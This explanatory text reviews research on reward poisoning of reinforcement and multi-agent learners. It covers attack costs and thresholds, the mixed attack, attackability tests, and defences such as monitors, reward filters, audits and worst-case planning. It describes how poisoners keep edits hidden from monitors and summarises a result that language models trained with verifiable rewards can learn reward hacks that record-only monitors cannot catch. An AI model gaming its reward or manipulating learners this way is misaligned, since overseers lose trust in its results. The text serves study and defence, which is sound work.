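The designer wants both prisoners to stay silent. It changes the payoffs only when exactly one confesses, giving −1.5 to the silent prisoner and −2.5 to the one who confesses. A prisoner now gets 0.5 less by confessing than by staying silent if the other stays silent, and 2.5 less if the other confesses.

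The designer's total cost grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, for three reasons. The designer leaves the target's payoffs alone, so a round in which both stay silent costs it nothing. Silence is now strictly dominant by at least $\delta = 0.5$, so by the earlier bound for strictly dominant actions, a prisoner with regret $R_i(T)$ has confessed at most $R_i(T)/\delta$ times. And a round off the target costs the designer at most a fixed amount $c$, which here is $3.5 + 1.5 = 5$. Together these give

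$$C(T) \le \frac{c}{\delta} \sum_i R_i(T)$$

For no-regret learners, the right-hand side grows more slowly than $T$. The simulated players used EXP3.P, a standard no-regret algorithm for players who see only their own rewards. Its regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so a hundred times as many rounds should raise the total cost only about tenfold. In the simulations, the total cost rose from about 7,100 after 10,000 rounds to about 300,000 after 10 million, a 40-fold increase for a thousand times as many rounds.

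The designer doesn't need to know which no-regret algorithm the players use, but it must make every target action better than the player's other actions by a positive gap $\delta$ without changing the target's own rewards. If it can't, it has to keep changing rewards even when the players do what it wants.

### A single learner

Zhang, Ma and colleagues studied poisoning the rewards of a Q-learning agent while it learns. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated Q value but acts at random with a small probability. The poisoner can change each reward by at most $\Delta$. It tries to minimise the number of rounds in which the agent's Q table does not favour the target policy, regardless of how much it changes the rewards within this limit.

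With a discount factor $\gamma$, changes of size $\Delta$ at every step add up to at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, so the poisoner can shift any Q value by at most that amount. Let $g$ be the largest amount by which the best action beats the target action in any state the poisoner cares about. The poisoner can lower one and raise the other, so it is certain to fail if

$$\Delta < \frac{(1-\gamma)\,g}{2}$$

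and Zhang and colleagues prove that it can succeed if

$$\Delta > \frac{(1+\gamma)\,g}{2}$$

These thresholds can be far apart. In the two-state example from the previous section, staying earns 1, moving earns 0, and the poisoner wants the agent always to move. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the gap $g$ is 1, so the poisoner fails with changes below 0.05 and can succeed with changes above 0.95. If it lowers the reward for staying and raises the reward for moving by the same amount, any amount above 0.5 is enough. But it then has to alter the reward at every step while the agent keeps moving. To alter rewards only when the agent stays, it would have to leave the reward for moving at 0 and push the reward for staying below 0, a change of more than 1.

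The poisoner's speed depends on whether it reacts to what the agent has learned. A non-adaptive poisoner changes rewards based only on the current state, action and next state. It has to wait for the agent to visit every part of the environment, which can take a number of steps exponential in the number of states. For example, suppose the agent has two actions, picks one at random 10 per cent of the time, and has learned to turn left everywhere along a corridor. It turns right with probability 0.05 at each step, so the chance of ten right turns in a row is about one in ten trillion.

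An adaptive poisoner also reads the agent's Q table and can lead the agent along the corridor by making each step to the right look worthwhile. The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues first teaches the agent what to do in the target state that is hardest to reach, then moves on to the next without disturbing what the agent has already learned. The number of off-target rounds is then polynomial in the number of states. However, the poisoner must be allowed to make larger changes to the rewards, and it can target only a few states because the bound grows exponentially with the number of target states.

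Researchers have since poisoned the rewards of agents that use neural networks instead of tables. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, by Xu and Singh (2025), and uses it as a baseline. The method rates an attack by the average distance between the agent's actions and the target's, the expected total change in rewards, and the largest single change.

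### Redesigning a game for several learners

The change to the prisoner's dilemma follows a general rule for one-step games. Suppose $d$ of the $M$ players choose their target actions, and write $u_i^0(a^\dagger)$ for player $i$'s original reward at the target. The designer pays player $i$

$$u_i(a) = \begin{cases} u_i^0(a^\dagger) + \left(1 - \dfrac{d}{M}\right)\rho & \text{if } i \text{ plays its target action} \\[2ex] u_i^0(a^\dagger) - \dfrac{d}{M}\,\rho & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

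Each player's target action is then better by exactly $(1 - 1/M)\rho$, whatever the others do. The bonuses and penalties in any round cancel, so if the target's original payoffs sum to zero, the redesigned game is zero-sum. If the game doesn't need to be zero-sum, the designer can save money by keeping any original payoff that already favours the target by more than the rule requires.

The three-player volunteer's dilemma illustrates the result. A player who volunteers gets 0, and one who doesn't gets 1 if somebody else volunteers and −10 if nobody does. The designer wants everyone to volunteer and sets $\rho = 1$.

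| Other players who volunteer | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteering, original | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Volunteering, redesigned | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Not volunteering, original | −10 | 1 | 1 |
| Not volunteering, redesigned | −10 | −1/3 | −2/3 |

Wu also simulated a tragedy of the commons, in which two farmers can each graze up to 15 sheep on a shared pasture and the price of a sheep falls as the total rises. In equilibrium each farmer grazes 12, but they would earn the most together with 20 in total, so the designer's target is 10 each. The table gives the share of rounds in which all players chose the target, with the designer's average cost per round in brackets. Each figure is an average over five runs.

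| Rounds | Prisoner's dilemma | Volunteer's dilemma | Commons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 85% (0.71) | 60% (0.98) | 41% (9.4) |
| 100,000 | 94% (0.28) | 82% (0.44) | 77% (4.2) |
| 1 million | 98% (0.09) | 94% (0.15) | 92% (1.4) |
| 10 million | 99% (0.03) | 98% (0.05) | 98% (0.5) |

The costs fall as the theory predicts, but slowly. The two farmers, with 16 actions each, still missed the target in most of the first 10,000 rounds, so a long-run guarantee would be of little help to a designer who needs results within a few hundred rounds.

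### When the target already pays the minimum

The rule requires the target's rewards to lie strictly inside the permitted range. Suppose a designer wants one rock-paper-scissors player always to choose rock and the other always to choose paper. The first player then loses every round and receives the lowest possible reward, so the designer can't make any other action look worse. Without changing the target's rewards, the largest gap the designer can create between rock and the player's other actions is zero.

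Wu's solution is to pay for a gap at the target but let it shrink over time. In round $t$, the designer makes the target actions better by an amount proportional to $t^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ between 0 and $1/2$, and changes the target's rewards by a similar amount. A smaller gap makes each round cheaper but allows more deviations. With regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ and a gap that has shrunk to $T^{-\beta}$, the number of deviations is at most of order $T^{1/2+\beta}$. The changes at the target add up to about $T^{1-\beta}$, so

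$$C(T) \lesssim T^{1/2+\beta} + T^{1-\beta}$$

The two terms balance at $\beta = 1/4$, where both are of order $T^{3/4}$, which is more than the $\sqrt{T}$ of the ordinary case but less than $T$. With $\beta = 0.2$, the simulated players chose the target in 34 per cent of rounds after 10,000 rounds and 88 per cent after 10 million, while the average cost per round fell from 1.7 to 0.40.

In rock-paper-scissors a player can only win, lose or tie, so a designer can't give a payoff of 0.75. Wu therefore draws a win or a loss at random, with probabilities that give the right average. The players learn almost as quickly as they do with fractional payoffs. But by round 10 million, the designer tells the first player that it has lost in about 97 to 99 per cent of rounds, whatever either player chooses.

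### Games with several steps

In a one-step game, the best gap is never below zero, because the designer can lower the reward for any deviation to the minimum. In a Markov game, it can be negative, because a player may deviate to reach a better state, and the designer can't make that state worse without affecting players who follow the target. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) proves this with a two-step game in which two agents always receive the same reward.

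Each agent can cooperate or defect, and the poisoner wants both agents to always defect. If both defect at the first step, they move to a poor state with probability 0.9 and a rich state with probability 0.1. Any other pair of actions reverses these probabilities. Joint defection earns each agent 0.2 at the first step, 0.1 in the poor state and 0.9 in the rich state. All rewards must stay between 0 and 1.

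An agent that follows the target earns an expected $0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.38$. If the agent instead cooperates at the first step and defects at the second, while the other agent always defects, it earns an expected $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$, even if the poisoner cuts its first reward to 0. The best gap is therefore $0.38 - 0.82 = -0.44$, so the poisoner has to alter the target's rewards in every episode, however long the agents have been learning.

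The poisoner's cost then grows in proportion to the number of episodes, but it can still be low. The lowest-cost attack cuts the reward for joint defection in the rich state from 0.9 to just under 0.35. Agents that follow the target reach that state in only one episode out of ten, so the average cost is just over 0.055 per agent per episode, which a poisoner with a large enough budget might accept.

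Liu and Lai's theorem covers only poisoners whose changes depend on the current state and actions. A poisoner that remembered the first step could cut the rewards in the rich state if an agent had cooperated to get there, and leave them unchanged otherwise. But learners that treat a state's rewards as independent of how they reached it would average the altered rewards with the unaltered ones from target play, so this might not deter them from cooperating either.

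### Changing actions as well as rewards

Liu and Lai also consider a poisoner that can replace an agent's action before it reaches the environment. The agent doesn't notice and attributes the result to the action it chose. Replacing actions isn't enough on its own either. Consider a one-step game where both agents earn 1 if they cooperate, 0.5 if only one does and 0.1 if neither does. A poisoner that wants both to defect can't make cooperating earn less than 0.1, which the agents already get when both defect. To make defecting the better choice, it would have to keep replacing actions in every round, even when the agents defect. Changing rewards would work here, since the poisoner could lower the reward for cooperating to 0.

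A poisoner that can change both actions and rewards can use what Liu and Lai call the mixed attack. The poisoner does nothing when an agent chooses its target action, but replaces any other action with the target action and gives the agent a reward of 0. The environment therefore always develops as if every agent had followed the target, so an agent that deviates can't reach a better state and loses its reward for that step.

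If every target reward is at least $R_{\min} > 0$, and each of $m$ agents has regret of at most $R(T)$, the expected cost satisfies

$$C(T) \le \frac{2m\,R(T)}{R_{\min}}$$

The factor of 2 arises because each deviation adds up to 1 to the cost for changing the action and up to 1 for changing the reward. In the game with rich and poor states, $R_{\min}$ is 0.1, so the cost is at most 40 times the regret of one agent. The poisoner needs to know only the target, not the game's rewards or transitions or the agents' algorithms. But it must control the actions the agents actually take, which is a much stronger power than changing the rewards they receive.

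For some targets, the poisoner needs to change only rewards or only actions. A poisoner limited to rewards can reduce the reward for each deviation by the most the agent could later gain from it. For the reduced rewards to stay within the permitted range, the target's rewards have to be high and all rewards have to be close together. With ten steps and a maximum reward of 1, the highest and lowest rewards can differ by at most about 0.11. A poisoner limited to actions can succeed if every state has some joint action that is worse than the target for every agent. When an agent deviates, the poisoner sometimes replaces all the agents' actions with that joint action, and it does this more often when more agents deviate. Liu and Lai present both conditions as sufficient, but acknowledge that they are strict and may not hold in practice.

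Their simulations ran for 10 million episodes with agents using V-learning, an algorithm in which each agent learns separately. In the game with rich and poor states, the mixed attack's cost grew more slowly than the number of episodes, while the costs of the reward-only and action-only attacks grew in proportion to it. For an easier target, with cooperation everywhere except in the rich state, all three costs grew slowly.

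A poisoner may know what it wants to achieve but not which joint behaviour would achieve it. Liu and Lai let such a poisoner take over the agents' actions for an initial period, give every agent a constant reward of 1, and use the time to find a good joint behaviour to target. If this period lasts $K^{2/3}$ out of $K$ episodes, the total cost against V-learning is also of order $K^{2/3}$. They tested the method on three simulated robots that collect empty cans, aiming either to help one robot or to harm the other two. It did nearly as well as a poisoner that knew the best target from the start.

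### Paying learners openly

A designer that acts openly may only be able to influence agents by paying them. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2024) studies a mediator that watches no-regret learners play the same game repeatedly and tries to guide them to an equilibrium of its choice. The mediator can add payments to their rewards but cannot reduce them.

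In the stag hunt, for example, hunters who understood the promise of 3.1 for hunting the stag alone never collected it, but learners have to discover its effect by trying, so the designer has to pay at first. With the promise in place, hunting hares adds at least 0.1 to a hunter's regret, and the designer pays 3.1 only when exactly one hunter hunts hares. The designer's total payments are therefore at most 31 times the hunters' combined regret, and the average payment per round goes to zero.

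*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* proves that no fixed total budget is enough in general to steer players to the desired equilibrium, but that a budget that grows more slowly than the number of rounds can suffice. If the mediator observes the players' full strategies, a constant limit on the payment per round is enough. If it sees only the moves they make, such a limit still works in one-step games but not in every game with several moves.

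The average payment can approach zero only if the target is already an equilibrium. Otherwise the designer has to continue paying, as it did to keep the guard at A in the patrol game.

### When poisoning fails

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a test for whether a single-learner environment is vulnerable to reward poisoning. They call an environment attackable for a given target if, against any no-regret learner, some poisoner can make the learner follow the target in all but a vanishing share of $T$ episodes, with total corruption that grows more slowly than $T$. Otherwise, the environment is intrinsically robust.

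The setting is a linear Markov decision process, in which a list of $d$ numbers $\phi(s,a)$, called features, describes each state-action pair. The expected reward at step $h$ is $\phi(s,a)^\top \theta_h$ for some parameters $\theta_h$, and the transitions are also linear in the features. A learner that uses this structure can generalise from each reward it receives to other actions with related features.

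An agent's assumptions about how rewards are structured can defeat a poisoner. Suppose a guard can patrol for one hour, for a reward of 0.3, or for two hours, for a reward of 0.6. The guard assumes that rewards are proportional to hours. A poisoner who wants short patrols could set the reward for long ones to zero. But as the guard settled on short patrols, it would collect more evidence that one hour is worth 0.3, and would conclude again that two hours are worth 0.6.

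The test looks for false reward parameters $\theta_h^\dagger$ that give the target policy $\pi^\dagger$ the largest possible gap $\epsilon$, where $Q^\dagger_h$ is the Q function under the false rewards:

$$\max_{\epsilon,\,\theta^\dagger}\ \epsilon$$

subject to

$$Q^\dagger_h(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ge Q^\dagger_h(s,a) + \epsilon \quad \text{for all } a \ne \pi^\dagger(s)$$

$$\phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top \theta_h^\dagger = \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top \theta_h, \qquad \lVert \theta_h^\dagger \rVert \le \sqrt{d}$$

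The first two constraints apply at every state and step that the target policy reaches. Because of the equality, the poisoner changes no rewards when the learner follows the target policy. The last constraint limits the size of the false parameters. It is quadratic and the others are linear, so this is a convex quadratic program that standard solvers can handle. If the best gap $\epsilon^*$ is positive, the environment is attackable. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues claim that otherwise it is robust.

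With hours divided by 2 as its only feature, the guard has $\phi = 0.5$ for a short patrol and 1 for a long one, and $\theta = 0.6$. The equality requires $\theta^\dagger = 0.6$, so $\epsilon^* = 0.3 - 0.6 = -0.3$.

If $\epsilon^*$ is positive, the poisoner can use the false rewards whenever the learner deviates, and the argument from the prisoner's dilemma applies. For a negative $\epsilon^*$, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues consider a learner called LSVI-UCB, which fits linear Q values to its experience and adds a bonus for actions it knows little about. Suppose a poisoner could keep this learner on the target with little total corruption. The learner would then see the target's rewards in nearly every episode, with too little corruption to affect their average, and would estimate the target's value correctly. Since it kept choosing the target, its estimates for the alternatives could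 not be higher. Those estimates would correspond to false rewards that leave the target's rewards unchanged and give a gap of at least zero, which contradicts a negative $\epsilon^*$.

### How far the test reaches

An environment is attackable only if a poisoner can succeed against every no-regret learner, so one resistant learner is enough to make it intrinsically robust. Other learners in the same environment may still be easy to poison. If the guard kept a separate average for each length of patrol, for example, a poisoner who gave no reward for two-hour patrols would soon stop it from trying them, even though it would still be a no-regret learner. The robustness therefore depends on both the environment and a learner that generalises in the right way.

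The claim is also too strong when $\epsilon^*$ is exactly zero. The argument for this case considers only fixed false rewards that leave the target untouched, and Wu's shrinking payments avoid both restrictions. Suppose an hour of patrol earns nothing, so that short and long patrols tie and $\epsilon^*$ is 0. A poisoner can impose a small hourly penalty on the guard and shrink it slowly over time. Short patrols are then always strictly better, and if the penalty shrinks slowly enough, even LSVI-UCB will settle on them, at a total cost that grows more slowly than $T$. Exact ties are rare, but errors in the inputs also do the most damage near ties.

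Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues measured this damage by adding noise to the reward parameters and checking whether the test result changed. They used artificial environments with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 features, with 100 cases in each group.

| Noise level | Clearly attackable | Near the boundary | Clearly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 94% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 73% | 99% |
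| 0.2 | 98% | 60% | 100% |

Noise in the transitions never changed the conclusion, but even a little noise in the features often did. This is a serious weakness in practice, because the features of a realistic task usually have to be learned from data.

A poisoner that doesn't know the environment has to estimate it first. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a two-stage method that steers the learner while gathering data for about $\sqrt{T}$ episodes, then switches to fixed penalties for deviating. Its attack cost is of order $T^{3/4}$ if several conditions hold, including that both stages find a positive gap. If the method doesn't find one, a different attack may still work.

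### Testing the predictions

The main experiments used three standard control tasks. The poisoner wanted a two-legged robot to run backwards instead of forwards, a car to climb the hill on its left instead of the one on its right, and a pendulum to stay at 90 degrees instead of balancing upright. These tasks are not linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained a neural network to find features that make them approximately linear. Different training runs gave different features, and the test classed some as attackable and others as robust.

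They collected 100 cases of each class for each task and poisoned a learner for up to 20,000 episodes, with full knowledge of the learned model. To see whether the cost was levelling off, they fitted a straight line to the cumulative cost in the first 500 episodes and checked whether later costs fell below it. They also checked whether the learner ended up behaving as the poisoner wanted. The table gives the percentage of cases that matched the prediction.

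| Task | Attackable: cost levelled off | Attackable: target reached | Robust: cost did not level off | Robust: target not reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| Car on a hill | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The poisoner reached its target in 97 to 100 per cent of the cases predicted to be attackable and failed in 88 to 95 per cent of those predicted to be robust, depending on the task and the measure. In another task, with a small grid and a finite number of states, the predictions were right in 93 to 100 per cent of cases.

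These results are good evidence that the test can distinguish easy cases from hard ones once the features are fixed. They don't show that any task is itself robust, since each task supplied 100 cases of both kinds. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge that the test gives no guarantee for the original environment, although they conclude that it accurately predicts attack success there. Retraining the features could reverse the test's result for the same task.

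A failure to learn could also explain the robust cases. To obtain enough robust and non-robust cases, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues stopped some training runs early and tuned the settings by hand. Features from an unfinished run may be too poor for a learner to master any behaviour. A robot that learns nothing will not run backwards, so the behavioural measure would count the attack as failed. Comparing each case with the same learner trained on uncorrupted rewards would show whether the learner resisted the attack or failed to learn.

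Their plots add weaker evidence because they measure the distance between the learner's policy and the target policy by comparing the weights of the two neural networks. This distance shrinks in attackable cases but not in robust ones. However, networks with quite different weights can behave identically, so a large distance does not prove that an attack failed. The percentages in the table do not depend on this measure.

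The theorem and the experiments concern one learner at a time. With several learners, the poisoner also has to consider how each agent's reward depends on the others' actions. Liu and Lai give only conditions under which poisoning is sure to work. For their game with rich and poor states, the best gap, −0.44, is easy to calculate by hand. A general test for several learners would have to find the best gap when all the agents simultaneously generalise from their own rewards and change their behaviour.

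## Detecting corrupted rewards and learning in spite of them

How visible a reward edit is depends on what the monitor compares, so a small edit can still be noticeable. Researchers studying reward poisoning often assume that small changes are hidden. McMahan and colleagues, for instance, say that someone corrupting data would want to change as little as possible to avoid detection.

A monitor can check the size of the edits, the rewards that agents actually receive, the form and value of the equilibrium they reach, or how well the rewards fit trusted data. The table applies these checks to two edits of the patrol game from the section on costs. The first lowers the guard's payoff for meeting the intruder at B from 0 to −1.1, so that the guard always stands at A and the intruder always hits B. The second sets the guard's loss from an undefended hit to 4/3 at both sites, so that each player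 chooses either site with probability 1/2.

| What the monitor compares | Guard A, hit B | Fair coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the edits | One change of 1.1 | Changes of 1/3 and 2/3 |
| Rewards received in play | All genuine | Half of them altered |
| Form of the equilibrium | Pure instead of mixed | Still mixed |
| Value of the game | −1 instead of −2/3 | Still −2/3 |
| Fit with trusted data for each outcome | Poor for one outcome, which never occurs | Poor for two outcomes, which occur half the time |

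### Size of the edits

A monitor with an exact copy of the original rewards will detect any edit, however small. Size matters only if the monitor has to allow for some discrepancy, for example because the rewards are noisy. Even then, an edit with a small total change can change one payoff by a large amount. The smallest edit for "guard A, hit B", measured by total change, moves a single payoff by 1.1 in a table whose payoffs range from −2 to 0. A monitor that flags any payoff that has moved by more than 1 would catch this edit but miss the coin-toss edit, whose total change is nearly as large.

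A smaller edit can also be more visible in play. Two edits restored the usual mixtures in the two-night contest, and the players encounter the smaller one four times as often as the larger one.

### Rewards received in play

Once the guard always stands at A and the intruder always hits B, the guard receives −1 every night, which is its true payoff. A monitor that checked each of these rewards against the true payoff would find no discrepancy. The altered payoff keeps the guard at A only through what the guard expects it would earn at B.

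Many cheap attacks have this property, including the ones that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use in attackable environments.

The monitor can catch the altered payoff if the guard keeps exploring. Suppose the guard still tries B on 1 per cent of nights, and the monitor checks a random 1 per cent of all rewards. The altered payoff then occurs on average once in 100 nights, and the monitor checks it once in 10,000. A monitor that checks only the nights when the guard is at B would need about 100 nights to find it.

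Checks are also more productive early on, when learners explore most and leave the target most often.

### Form and value of the equilibrium

Wu and colleagues call a mixed equilibrium "harder to detect" than a pure one, because most games have mixed ones. How much a pure equilibrium reveals depends on the size of the game. In a zero-sum table of $m$ by $n$ payoffs, a pure equilibrium is an entry that is the highest in its column and the lowest in its row. If the payoffs are independent random draws from a continuous distribution, the probability that such an entry exists is

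$$\frac{m!\,n!}{(m+n-1)!}$$

This probability is $2/3$ when each player has two actions, so a pure equilibrium would not be unusual in a game as small as the patrol game. With ten actions each, it is about 1 in 9,200. However, payoffs in real games are not random, and many games have an obviously best action, so a monitor that treated every pure equilibrium as suspect would raise many false alarms.

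A monitor that knows what the game's value should be can detect some reward edits by checking whether the value has changed. This check catches the edit that targets pure strategies but not the one that targets coin tosses. A designer can choose the value along with the equilibrium, so an unchanged value is no evidence that the rewards are genuine.

A monitor can detect the coin-toss edit sooner from the guard's behaviour than from its losses. The guard stands at A half the time instead of two-thirds. If nights were independent, a monitor could tell these frequencies apart after about 90 nights, with 5 per cent false alarms and 5 per cent misses. The guard's true average loss rises only from $2/3$ to $3/4$, and detecting this with the same error rates would take about 870 nights of trusted measurements.

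The frequency test is less reliable when the agents are learning. No-regret learners can cycle around the equilibrium of the unmodified patrol game without converging, so a test that covers only part of a cycle could flag ordinary learning as corruption.

### Fit with trusted data

A monitor may have a trusted sample of rewards, such as measurements from before anyone could have tampered with the system. It can detect both edits in the table by comparing this sample with the current rewards separately for each joint action. The power of this test for each joint action depends on how many trusted records there are of that action. If the agents nearly always played the same joint action, the sample will contain few records of the others.

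Pooling all the rewards is easier but can be badly misleading. In the original equilibrium of the patrol game, the guard's rewards have a mean of $-2/3$ and a standard deviation of $2/3$. The false reward of −1.1 is only 0.65 standard deviations from the mean, while the true reward of 0 that it replaces is one standard deviation away. The false reward therefore scores as less of an outlier than the true one. A test that rejected everything more than one standard deviation from the mean would discard every genuine reward of −2, and the guard would never learn how bad it is to leave A undefended.

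The coin-toss edit is easy to spot in a pooled sample. The original rewards are always 0, −1 or −2, so a single reward of $-4/3$ shows that something has changed, even though it is not an outlier.

### When the record cannot settle the question

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves a general limit on monitors that see only the training record. The paper studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker scores a language model's answers. The model may learn to produce reward hacks, which are wrong answers that the checker accepts. The monitor sees the prompts, answers, scores and policy updates, but not which answers are correct.

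The proof compares two situations. In one, every answer that the checker accepts is correct, and in the other, some are hacks. The checker gives the same scores in both, so training produces the same record. A monitor that applies a fixed rule to the record must make the same decision in both situations, and one of those decisions is wrong. A randomised monitor does no better, because it raises the alarm equally often in both:

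$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{hacks}) = P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{no hacks})$$

For hacks that leave such a record, the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate. A monitor with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate will therefore catch only 5 per cent of these hacks.

The same argument applies to the guard that always stands at A, although the theorem is not about poisoning. The guard's record contains only rewards of −1. The payoff for meeting the intruder at B might be −1.1, or it might be 0 with a poisoner ready to change it. The record is the same either way, so the monitor cannot distinguish the two cases without information from another source.

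### Filtering the reward stream

Some defences try to remove corrupted rewards before the agent learns from them. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (Tashman and Cherkaoui, 2026) tests a simple filter in a simulated radio network. A single learning agent controls a transmitter's beam and a surface of small elements that reflect the signal to the receivers. Its reward is the receivers' total data rate, minus a penalty for using more energy than the surface has collected. When the agent is doing well, an attacker either reverses the sign of the reward or scales it down.

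The filter first collects ten clean rewards to estimate their mean and standard deviation. It then clips each new reward to the range from −2 to 2 and discards it if it is more than two standard deviations from the running mean. Averaged over ten runs, the agent's data rate under the sign-reversal attack was higher and steadier with the filter. A stricter limit of one standard deviation also worked well.

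Tashman and Cherkaoui report the agent's average reward, but not how many corrupted rewards the filter missed or how many clean ones it discarded. It could discard many clean rewards, because it updates its mean and standard deviation using only the rewards it has accepted. Discarding extreme rewards lowers the standard deviation, which narrows the accepted range and leads to more discards. If clean rewards followed a fixed normal distribution, a limit of two standard deviations would eventually discard about 15 per cent of them, compared with about 5 per cent at the start. With a limit of one standard deviation, the range would keep shrinking until the filter discarded almost everything. The agent's good results under the stricter limit suggest that this did not happen, but only a count of the discards could confirm this.

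Tashman and Cherkaoui expect the filter to work against many kinds of manipulation, but they compared results with and without it only for sign reversal. Scaling a reward down usually changes it less than reversing its sign, so scaling down should be harder to filter out. In one of their tests, scaling down also harmed the agent more than sign reversal did.

The filter also needs uncorrupted rewards at the start and a fairly steady environment. Other learners make the environment less steady. For example, a guard's rewards can change abruptly when a real intruder switches sites, and the filter can wrongly flag this change as corruption.

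### Choosing what to re-measure

A monitor that can measure some true rewards for itself can escape the limits of the record, and it may not need to measure many. To confirm that a pure joint action is a strict equilibrium, it needs each player's true reward at the target and for each way of deviating alone. With $n$ players and $A$ actions each, this involves

$$1 + n(A-1)$$

joint actions, out of $A^n$. For ten players with two actions each, that is 11 out of 1,024. If the target was not an equilibrium under the true rewards, at least one of these rewards must be false.

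In the patrol game, the decisive measurement is the reward when the guard stands at B and the intruder hits B. If rewards are exact, one measurement is enough. If each has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average of nine measurements can distinguish 0 from −1.1 with an error rate of about 5 per cent in each direction. Randomly checking the rewards that occur in play would take thousands of nights to catch this outcome even once.

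An audit therefore has to include outcomes that rarely or never occur, and the monitor may have to arrange them on purpose. Outside a simulator, this can be expensive or dangerous, since a guard who leaves A to test B takes a real risk. For a Markov game, the monitor must repeat the audit at every state and step, including states that play does not reach, and must have trusted knowledge of the transitions.

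Passing the audit shows that the target is stable under the true rewards, but an attacker may still have steered the agents towards it. In the stag hunt, for example, a false reward of 3.1 for hunting the stag alone would remove the equilibrium in which both hunt hares. The audit would miss this false reward because it checks only what a hunter earns when both hunt the stag and what that hunter would earn by switching to hares. This problem does not arise in a two-player zero-sum game, where a strict equilibrium is the only equilibrium.

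The audit is larger for a mixed equilibrium because the monitor has to check every action of one player against every action the other sometimes uses. In the patrol game, that means checking all four outcomes.

A learner could also verify some of its rewards as it learns, and it gains most by checking those for actions it seldom takes. A no-regret learner that settles on the target takes other actions so rarely that it could verify every reward they bring, or stop after a few consistent measurements of each outcome. The checks have to start early, before the false rewards discourage the learner from trying other actions.

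### Planning for the worst case

A learner that cannot verify anything may still be able to limit the damage if it knows how the poisoner works. In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) study a single agent that receives a complete but poisoned reward function. They assume that the poisoner made the smallest change, measured by Euclidean distance, that puts its target policy ahead of every other deterministic policy by a margin $\epsilon$. The agent works out which true reward functions such a poisoner could have turned into the observed one, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value over all of them.

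Suppose a guard can patrol one of three routes, with true rewards of 1 for North, 0 for South and −1 for West. A poisoner wants the guard to choose South, and wants South's reward to exceed the others by at least 0.1. The smallest change that achieves this lowers North to 0.45 and raises South to 0.55. West stays at −1 because it is already far enough below South.

The guard sees that South is best and North is exactly 0.1 behind. A poisoner that changes no more than it must would leave exactly this gap, so North may once have been better. West is much further behind, which means that the poisoner had no reason to touch it. The true rewards must therefore be $0.45 + \alpha$ for North and $0.55 - \alpha$ for South, for some unknown $\alpha \ge 0$. If the guard chooses the routes with probabilities $\pi_N$, $\pi_S$ and $\pi_W$, its true average reward is

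$$0.45\,\pi_N + 0.55\,\pi_S - \pi_W + \alpha\,(\pi_N - \pi_S)$$

If South were more likely than North, a large $\alpha$ could make this value arbitrarily low. The guard's best choice is to patrol North and South half the time each. The terms with $\alpha$ then cancel, and the guard earns 0.5 whatever the poisoner did. An undefended guard would choose South and earn 0, while a guard that knew the true rewards would choose North and earn 1.

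The general method works in the same way. The agent lists every change of a single action in a single state that would make the target policy worse by exactly $\epsilon$. Let $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}$ be the target policy $\pi^\dagger$ with that one action changed. If $\hat{R}$ is the reward function that the agent sees, the possible true rewards are

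$$R = \hat{R} + \sum_{(s,a)} \alpha_{s,a}\left(\psi^{\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}} - \psi^{\pi^\dagger}\right), \qquad \alpha_{s,a} \ge 0$$

where the sum covers only the changes on the list. The agent maximises its value under $\hat{R}$, subject to the condition that none of these terms can lower its true value. This is a linear program. Its solution comes with a guarantee that the agent's true value is at least as high as the value it sees.

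Banihashem and colleagues also bound how far the agent falls short of the best policy. If actions do not affect which states come next, the defence roughly halves the shortfall, apart from terms that depend on the margin and the poisoned rewards. In the example, the shortfall drops from 1 to 0.5. The bound weakens as actions have more influence on later states. Beyond a certain point it can fail, and for some possible true rewards the defended agent can do worse than the target policy by an arbitrarily large amount.

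In a simulated chain of four states, the true score was 0.34 for the best policy, 0.03 for the defended policy and −0.42 for the target policy. So the defence avoided a negative score but achieved only a small fraction of the best possible score. (The caption swaps the target policy's true and poisoned scores, which contradicts its own conclusion that the defence helps.)

### What the learner has to know about the poisoner

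The agent rarely knows the margin $\epsilon$. Banihashem and colleagues instead let it set an upper limit and treat the smallest gap below that limit as the possible margin. If the rewards are poisoned and the limit is high enough, the agent finds the same policy as it would if it knew the margin. If the limit is too low, the agent detects no poisoning and adopts the attacker's target policy.

A high limit reduces the guard's reward when nobody has changed the rewards. If North were really worth 0.45 and South 0.55, the suspicious guard would still split its time between them and earn 0.5 instead of 0.55. The guard cannot tell whether the rewards have been changed. Banihashem and colleagues leave open how to choose the limit against a poisoner that anticipates the defence, though they note that a larger margin requires the poisoner to make larger changes to the rewards.

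The defence looks for gaps exactly equal to the margin, so noise can hide an attack. In simulations, random noise added after the attack did more harm than noise in the original rewards. Accepting gaps only roughly equal to the margin helped when rewards were noisy but could reduce performance when they were exact. The defended agent still did better on average than an undefended one at every noise level tested.

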